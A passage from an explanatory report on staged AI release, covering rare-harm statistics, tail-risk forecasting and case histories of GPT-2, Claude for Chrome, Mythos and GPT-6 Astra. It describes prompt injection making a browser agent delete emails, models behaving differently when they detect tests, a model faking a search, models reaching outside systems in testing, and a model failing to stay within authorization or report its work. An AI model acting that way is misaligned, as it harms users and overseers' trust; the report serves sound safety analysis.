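Now suppose reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the improper ones they see. During the pilot they can check all 300, which reduces the expected loss to $32,850 a year. That looks very safe. At 1,644 refunds a day, they can check only a random sample, and the share they stop falls to:

0.85 × 600 ÷ 1,644 = 0.31

The expected loss rises to about $828,000, far above the limit. The reviewers are as good as before, but they now see only about a third of the refunds. With the same staff, the company could handle at most 920 refunds a day. To handle 1,644, it would need to review 1,451 of them.

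If the company requires approval for every refund but can review only 600 a day, the backlog grows by 1,044 a day. If it pays first and checks later, it has to recover improper refunds after the money has gone out. Even if it recovers half of what it finds, the expected loss is about $1 million.

The same problem supports Srivastava's rule that evidence gathered under closer human review can never be used to justify looser review. A company can apply pilot evidence to a higher volume, but only up to six times the pilot's, and it must justify how much worse it expects its controls to perform.

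For example, suppose reviewers catch all 59 of the fake improper refunds the company plants during the pilot. The company plans for 1,451 reviews a day after widening and assumes reviewers will be 85% as effective at that higher volume. The framework therefore lowers its estimate of the share they catch from 85% to about 72%. The expected loss is about $435,000, so the evidence is insufficient. If the company repeats the test at the full volume and the reviewers again catch all 59, the design passes.

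The ban on using evidence from closer review is a sensible default for deciding whether to reduce review, because the company doesn't learn from it what customers will try once they discover that nobody is checking. But the ban may sometimes be too strict. If the company records each decision the AI makes before a clerk corrects it, the company learns something about how the system would perform alone, which is useful for planning the next test.

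One real case is the software company that He and colleagues studied, which let automated review replace some human review while the amount of code was growing. Under Srivastava's rule, good results from the period when people reviewed 89% of changes couldn't justify that decision. The company would need new evidence from the less closely reviewed work, and the share of changes that developers later undid is only a small part of that evidence.

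The framework also requires companies to discount a pilot's financial benefits when they expand. In the refund example, the cautious estimate must stay above $100,000 a year. It is about $165,000 if 85% of the measured effect carries over and $109,000 if 70% does, but only $35,000 if half does. The assumption that the effect will carry over is based on eight weekly observations, so the decision could easily depend on a guess.

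The formula for losses has a similar weakness, because it fixes the share of improper refunds at 1%. If fraudsters learn to fool the system and the share doubles to 2%, the company would have to stop 87.5% of improper refunds instead of 75%. Its reviewers would miss that target even if they checked every refund, because they catch only 85% of the improper ones they see.

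## How much can a limited release show about rare or irreversible harm?

A pilot reveals common errors quickly. If a system mishandles one refund in a hundred, a pilot with 300 refunds a day has a 95% chance of producing at least one such error on its first day. If it mishandles one in 100,000, the same pilot would produce one error about every eleven months on average. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce about ten errors daily, and even one may be too many if the harm can't be undone.

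### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes serious harm in a fraction p of its interactions, and the result of one interaction has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n interactions without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

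p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or haven't yet had a disaster of their own. The paper restricted the rule to groups of more than 30 patients because the approximation is poor for very small groups.

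A pilot with 200,000 clean interactions therefore has an upper bound of 3 ÷ 200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. At 100 million interactions a day, this bound allows up to 1,500 events a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the pilot alone can't show that.

A team can also choose a different confidence level, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests may matter when interpreting a pilot. The general upper bound on the event rate is −ln(α) ÷ n, where α is the chance the team accepts of seeing no events in n interactions if the true rate equals the bound. For 99% confidence this is about 4.6/n, so a clean record over the same 200,000 interactions would be consistent with up to 2,300 events a day.

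### How large must a stage be?

By the same rule, a gate should require about 3/p clean interactions to show that the rate is below p. The refund shop handles 40,000 requests a year, so it would need at least three years to show a rate below 1 in 40,000.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean interactions needed | Time at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 years |
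| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 750 years |

Drug researchers also use the rule of three to work out what a group of a given size can show. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in which researchers thought they could include 1,250 patients within two years. If none of those patients had liver problems, the rule would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. The rule works best for harm that would hardly ever happen without the system.

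The bound also limits what we can infer from a clean stage about the next one. If a stage of n interactions has no harmful events and the next stage is w times as large, the upper bound on expected events in the next stage is 3/n × wn = 3w. Uber's first widening, from 1% of users to 5%, would allow up to 15 expected events after a clean first day. To limit the next stage to one expected event, the previous stage would have to be three times as large as the next, but in a staged release each stage is larger than the last.

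A gate this strict also stops many good systems. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the shop requires 300,000 clean interactions. A system with half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. The shop could allow one event if it increased the sample to about 474,000, or two events with about 630,000. It should choose before the stage begins, because extending the test after each failure until the total looks acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

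All these numbers hold only if someone would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers notice only half of the events, the bound doubles. If they check only 2,000 of the 200,000 interactions, the sample is 2,000 and the bound is 1.5 in 1,000.

### The limits of testing

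Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In aviation, they commonly aim for a failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in the early 1990s that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software this way.

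Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If engineers know nothing else about a system and treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is:

t ÷ (t + s)

If engineers know only that a system has had a clean period, the chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean is only one half. If a clean pilot covers 1% of the system's eventual use, the chance that the other 99% will also be clean is 1%. Engineers usually know more than this, so these figures are a pessimistic starting point, but they show how little the clean record contributes.

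Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in 2016. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars' death rate was similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

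By then the software would have changed many times. A developer that updates an AI model every few months has the same problem, unless it can argue that evidence about the old version applies to the new one.

### What other evidence can add

Prior evidence is the most obvious help. A team may know how an earlier version performed or have good technical reasons to think a failure is unlikely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all such information, because "it is better to be candid than conservative".

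Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new version has a flaw which harms one user in 100,000, and that it is otherwise harmless. After 200,000 clean interactions, the chance of the flaw falls to about 1.5%. If the suspected flaw instead harms one user in a million, the chance falls only to 8.3%, so the team's confidence in the release must come almost entirely from what it believed beforehand. At 100 million interactions a day, that flaw would harm 100 people daily.

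Relying on an upper bound alone can also cause mistakes. Suppose clerks made two serious errors in 200,000 cases and an AI system made none in the same number. If the shop compares the clerks' measured rate of 1 in 100,000 with the system's upper bound of 1.5 in 100,000, the system looks worse even though it made fewer errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make those side effects seem more common than they are.

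Near misses are more frequent than harm, so a pilot can measure them sooner. If clerks stop 20 dangerous payments in 200,000 cases and miss one in 50 dangerous payments, the expected rate of harm is about 2 in a million cases. The team can estimate the miss rate with planted test cases. But the calculation covers only harm that clerks have a chance to stop, and it underestimates that harm if clerks become less careful after the release widens.

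Simulation lets a team examine far more cases before anyone uses the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI do this. They take conversations that users had with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They count the bad replies, then compare that count with what happens after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

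The researchers made predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4. Across all the releases they studied, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of behaviour where they could compare it with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The simulation was less useful when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

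In their largest error, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour they call calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and real systems, and think better engineering could fix much of it. But a team relying on this prediction would have approved the release even if its limit had been 5 per 100,000.

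The simulation also shares the pilot's main weakness, which is that it can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a million simulated ones. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

### Deliberate stress tests

Testers can try to cause a rare failure instead of waiting for it. But AI models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

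A stress test also usually shows that a failure is possible without showing how often it would happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address how often a given question leads to failure. They first showed that checking one answer per request isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

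Measuring how often a model gives a rare harmful answer can take a lot of compute, so researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the higher frequency. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance in the unsafe version and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the real model. The answer is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, so each appearance there counts as one thousandth of an event. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples from the real model, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing the answer even once.

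In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But it requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. The estimates also apply only to the questions tested. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia, without trying to trick the model, raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the first wording would have missed this higher risk, however precise the estimate.

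### Forecasting from answers that almost go wrong

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced by studying the chance that each query leads to a harmful answer. Even if every answer in a test is safe, some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful one, and how that risk rises among the worst queries may show what to expect from a larger set of queries.

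The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the chance p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that will matter after release.

Suppose a test with 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The straight line then implies the other three, because log p shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For simplicity, this example uses two points instead of ten.

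| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query expected among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A beta test of this size would almost certainly reveal no harm. According to the forecast, a release a thousand times larger would probably include a query with a substantial chance of producing harm.

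Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

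A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but a forecast with that margin is more useful than assuming that a clean test means no risk. The main results also measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information. There, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would exceed a 50% chance of harm.

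The combined risk of many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk.

The forecasting method assumes that the test queries resemble those after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that it did badly on real user messages marked as toxic, where they measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

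A small test can miss a kind of input entirely. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A million test prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts contain no information about how it responds to the rare ones, no method of extrapolating from them can predict the failure.

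Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to fail more predictably. On the toxic messages, the training cut the squared forecast error to about a third. But a model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In one experiment without their safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tried the training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

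Angell and colleagues had more success when they predicted the riskiest queries in one set from those in another. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded versions of 309 questions between the two sets, so nearly every question had versions in both. The test set was therefore unlikely to miss a whole kind of question, which is the problem Schwarzer and Niekum identified and one that a real pilot could still have.

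### When failures aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that each interaction is a separate trial with the same risk. Attackers break this assumption because they learn. If one customer finds wording that makes the refund system pay a false claim, others can copy it, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 may become 1 in 100 within days. A pilot with 300 customers and a $50 cap may not attract attackers at all, because a fraudster has little reason to spend a week looking for a weakness in it. Jones and colleagues explicitly leave out attackers who adjust to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't solve this problem.

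Copies of the same software can also share a flaw. A hospital might have 1,000 machines, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about one fails each year, and the hospital can repair it. If they all fail under the same condition, the average is the same, but none fail in most years and then all 1,000 fail together, which the hospital might not be able to manage.

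Running more copies in a pilot reveals little more about failures that affect every copy at once. Suppose all copies fail on any day when a supplier changes its data format. A pilot that handles 200,000 interactions over 30 days provides only 30 days of evidence about this failure. If no such failure occurs in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one failure day in ten. Running ten times as many copies for the same month would not change that bound.

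Using several different systems may reduce the danger, but a company can't just multiply their failure rates. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million cases only if their failures are independent. Two models trained on similar data may fail on the same cases. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to relying on several separately written versions of flight software.

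### Learning by deploying and learning by waiting

A larger release can reveal rare harm sooner, but it also exposes more people. Waiting can reveal harm without a larger release. If doctors follow the same 1,000 patients for another year, they may discover a slow side effect that wouldn't appear in 100,000 new patients within a week. Economists call learning from a larger release "learning by doing" and learning from the passage of time "learning by waiting".

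Which kind is available can decide how fast to release. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good and earning society $10 million a year for ten years. Otherwise it costs $30 million a year, and nobody can withdraw it. A full release now is worth, on average:

0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $300 million = $20 million

If society waits a year and learns the truth before releasing anything, it gives up one year of benefits but avoids the losses. The expected value is 0.8 × $90 million, or $72 million. If waiting teaches nothing, the expected value is $18 million, so starting at once would have been better.

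A third option is to release to 1% of users for a year. If this reveals whether the system is harmful, it is a very good choice, worth about $71.5 million even if the 1% can never be withdrawn. But if the harm is too rare to show up among 1% of users, the developer learns little more than it would by doing nothing, and widening the release later is still a gamble.

Economic models reach different conclusions partly because they assume different ways of learning. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about risks as time passes, which favours gradual adoption. In a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption because delaying it delays the information. Guerreiro and colleagues studied how to regulate developers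 whose beliefs about risk differ, and found that taxes are not enough because a tax that would stop a worried developer may not stop a confident one.

### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They imagine a firm that may know more about the technology than its regulator does. The firm is also more willing to take risks, because it bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain.

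The regulator first works out how it would release the technology if it were in charge. For example, it might allow 1,000 patients this year and 10,000 next year if no serious harm appears. The firm may then go more slowly than this plan but not faster, and the regulator revises the limit as it learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know and every appetite for risk their assumptions allow. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than its own plan. If the firm has private bad news, it can slow down, which also benefits society because society is less eager than the firm to expand.

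They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only one of the rules with the best guarantee would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it later, and it is this one. This is useful because a firm may ignore a strict rule if it expects the regulator to relax it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. More of a good technology is always better, and more of a bad one is always worse.
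- Nobody can reduce its scale once it has grown.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and both start with the same belief about the risk.
- The firm likes and dislikes the same outcomes as society, but gives relatively more weight to gains or less to losses.
- There is one firm, and the regulator can observe and limit how far it expands.

Competition weakens the last assumption, because society may still be harmed if one firm obeys the limit and a rival abroad doesn't. The assumption about scale fits published model weights better than a hosted service, which a company can usually shut down. Many technologies also help some people while harming others, or are safe at one scale but not at another.

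The proof concerns the worst case, so another rule could do better on average. It also doesn't specify how many users a regulator should allow. To calculate that number, the regulator would need to estimate the harm and how quickly evidence will arrive, and it doesn't know either for a new technology. The software firms' risk-budget algorithm does produce a number, but only for harm that a company can measure and add up.

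A slower release can give people time to reduce a risk as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow this, with harm becoming harder to fix as the technology grows. But extra time doesn't guarantee safety work. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety knowledge depends partly on how much computing power the company devotes to safety research. In one scenario, a full-speed programme has an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51% without delaying new capabilities. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and aren't a forecast, but they suggest that a release plan should specify how people will use any extra time.

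### Learning when one mistake may be irreparable

Many learning methods try every option because they assume that later gains can make up for early mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for choosing a web page's colour, but not for surgery. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies what a system can do if one action might cause unlimited harm.

In the "Heaven or Hell problem", an extreme case, a system must choose between an action with unlimited benefit and one with unlimited harm, and nothing indicates which is which. Trying one would reveal the answer, but too late to change the choice. No method of experimenting can solve this, so the system needs some safe source of information.

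In their model, a system receives a series of cases. For each one it can act, using a method that already works on familiar cases, or abstain, which always has a value of zero. If it abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. They measure regret, the difference between the value the system achieved and the value it could have achieved by making the best choice each time.

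Two limits have been proved. If cases can be unfamiliar enough, a system that always acts on its first case, however strange, can have infinite expected regret. A cautious system also fails if every case is very unfamiliar. It can't safely find out which actions would help, so its average regret need not shrink, however long it runs.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose a method that acts only on cases close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where results show that it does harm. The method relies on their assumption that similar cases have similar results. Suppose a familiar refund request gains the shop $1, and each step away from the familiar can reduce the result by at most $10. The shop can then lose at most $29 on a request three steps away. If it can afford to lose $30, it could let the system try the request and use the result to judge similar ones.

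If these assumptions hold and cases keep coming from the same mix, average regret falls towards zero over time. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of features needed to describe a case grows, so it is most useful for simple problems. A conversation with a language model has very many relevant features, and changing one word can matter a lot, as the reworded question about xenophobia showed.

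Another approach is to let the system ask a person for help when it encounters something unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut cite earlier work, including Plaut's own, that proves guarantees for systems that ask a limited number of questions. This suits a pilot better than a very large service, which may produce more questions than its experts can answer.

Abstaining must also be safe, and often it isn't. If the refund system declines an unusual request, a clerk can handle it the next day. But if a prescription system declines a renewal, the patient may run out of medicine, so the pilot needs a clinician who can take over in time.

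## How have AI developers staged their releases, and by what criteria?

AI developers have staged releases since at least 2019, mostly by choosing who gets a model first and adding others later. They now publish much about how they test their models, but they rarely say in advance what result would let them widen a release. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether a stage could have ended differently.

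### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to invent news stories, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse. It had trained the model in four sizes, so it published the weights of the smallest first. The table shows each step, with the credibility score out of 10 that people in a Cornell University survey gave the text.

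| Month in 2019 | Size (number of weights) | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first withheld the full model and adopted a "staged release" only in May. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, and others called it a publicity stunt.

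*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI watched for between release stages. OpenAI divided possible abusers into unskilled people, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. Staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. This was useful evidence about the first two groups but very weak evidence about state-backed hackers, who don't usually plan on public forums.

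OpenAI also gave four outside organisations early access to GPT-2, and reported their findings alongside its own when it released the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone. But the largest model's text was only slightly more convincing than the previous model's, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

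In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the full model. It didn't say how much misuse would be enough. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI published the full model partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Withholding it any longer would probably have protected very few people.

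In another early attempt at staged release, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer can stage access to a model only if it can keep the weights secure in the meantime.

### A browser agent and its attack rates

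Anthropic came closer to setting a proper condition for wider release with Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model click and fill out forms in a user's browser. The main danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if the user had written them. In one test, a fake email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's messages.

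Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude for Chrome for jobs such as expense reports. In August 2025 the company began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It asked for people whose work wasn't safety-critical or sensitive, and blocked Claude from financial websites. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that the company wanted to get the success rate of attacks "much closer to zero" before widening access, but it gives no target number.

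| Step | Who could use it | Successful attacks, with safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% (23.6% without the safeguards) | 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the Opus 4.5 model | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting |
| By August 2026 | Everyone on a paid plan | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

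The test changed at each step, so these figures cannot be read as a single trend. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, the measured attack success rate was 1.4%. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that later models resisted every attack in the original evaluation, so the company retired it and wrote a harder one. On the harder test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available that November, much the same system as the one released to Max subscribers. Before the general release, an Anthropic help page put the rate below 0.08% for a newer model, Opus 4.8, on an internal test.

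An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist repeated attacks much better than others. A release threshold of "below 5%" therefore means little unless it also specifies who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

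Some people thought even the pilot was premature. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a tool without complete protection. The pilot's users probably faced less risk than this, because Anthropic measured the rate in an autonomous mode, whereas Claude by default asked users to approve purchases and other risky actions.

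The general release removed some of that protection by letting Claude act without asking each time, though a separate classifier checks every action against the user's request. Anthropic thus gave more people access and gave the system more authority. Evidence from closely supervised use couldn't have justified this change, but Anthropic had run its test attacks in autonomous mode from the start. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic's three announcements give only test results and don't report how many pilot users encountered real attacks, or what happened to them.

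### Models that went to defenders first

In 2026 developers began holding back whole models because of what hackers might do with them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes the first such decision, in April. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a consortium whose members would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the company's first such account of a model it wasn't offering commercially.

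According to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic announced plans in early June to expand the consortium to about 200 organisations, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic had also said that models this capable needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release. A week after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocks hacking and sensitive biology requests. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

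Vetted organisations received Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and by late November 2026 it offered Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two are the same underlying model. A developer can therefore give more people access to a model while limiting its capabilities.

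Days after the June launch, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

That same month, shortly after an executive order set up voluntary vetting of new models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. The Trump administration approved the customers, whom OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI said the model was below the company's risk threshold, but that it couldn't foresee everything people might do by combining the model with other tools. The government hadn't finished its vetting framework, so outsiders had little way to know what the model needed to pass. OpenAI released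 the model to the public in July and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on December 23, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*.

On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to all users on several paid plans. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra has the protections OpenAI built for Astra. Reusing them makes sense, but OpenAI would need to test them again on Terra because a safeguard that works on one model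 can fail on another.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The decision covered only that model; OpenAI lists the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its improvements at office work but gives no figures for the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

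Google's first stage for Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. On 30 September, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold the model from the public for now. The first users were approved teams at organisations that Google had vetted through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that Google had announced who would get access next, but not when. Google kept testing the model and two weeks later opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Free users still had to wait. Google also kept a version with specialised cyber capabilities for vetted defenders, and The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that it planned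 to admit hundreds more.

| Release | First outside users | Wider release | Stated reason or condition | Evidence the developer made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, but only the smallest size | Full size after nine months | Partner findings or misuse could change the plan | Report on misuse, bias and detection |
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 subscribers | All paid plans within about a year | Attack success "much closer to zero" | Attack rates at each step |
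| Claude Mythos | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Restricted public version in under three months | Stronger cyber safeguards | 244-page model card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | Public in July 2026 | Government approval | Statement that it was below OpenAI's risk threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Planned for paying users within days | Safeguards for the Critical level | Its risk level |
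| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Never released; 6.2 followed in November | Not good enough at staying within scope | The reason for holding it back |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted Fairwind partners | Paying users after two weeks | Further testing | Model card covering its safety tests |

None of the stated conditions includes a numerical threshold. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a developer can stop a release without one. But without a written threshold, a company under commercial pressure can decide that almost any improvement is enough.

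### Use inside the company

A model's first real users are often the people who built it. Internal deployment helps because staff know whom to tell about a fault and the company can cut off their access at once. It can also produce evidence about performance. Google says that, inside the company, Argon raised the number of code changes submitted with AI agents by over 35% and reduced rollbacks by almost a third.

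Employees are unusual users, though. As with the refund shop's own staff, their use reveals little about how the system would cope with fraudsters.

Internal use can also harm outsiders. A model with an internet connection and permission to run code can reach other companies' systems before its release, as happened in several incidents during testing in 2026. So developers need gates and stopping rules for internal use too. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model that could work for long periods, then restored limited access under monitoring. Later that year it paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI made these decisions itself, and outsiders mostly had to rely on its account of them.

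### What the safety frameworks require

Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards those abilities require.

OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Help Net Security explains that a model with suitable tools can reach Critical in either of two ways:

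- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

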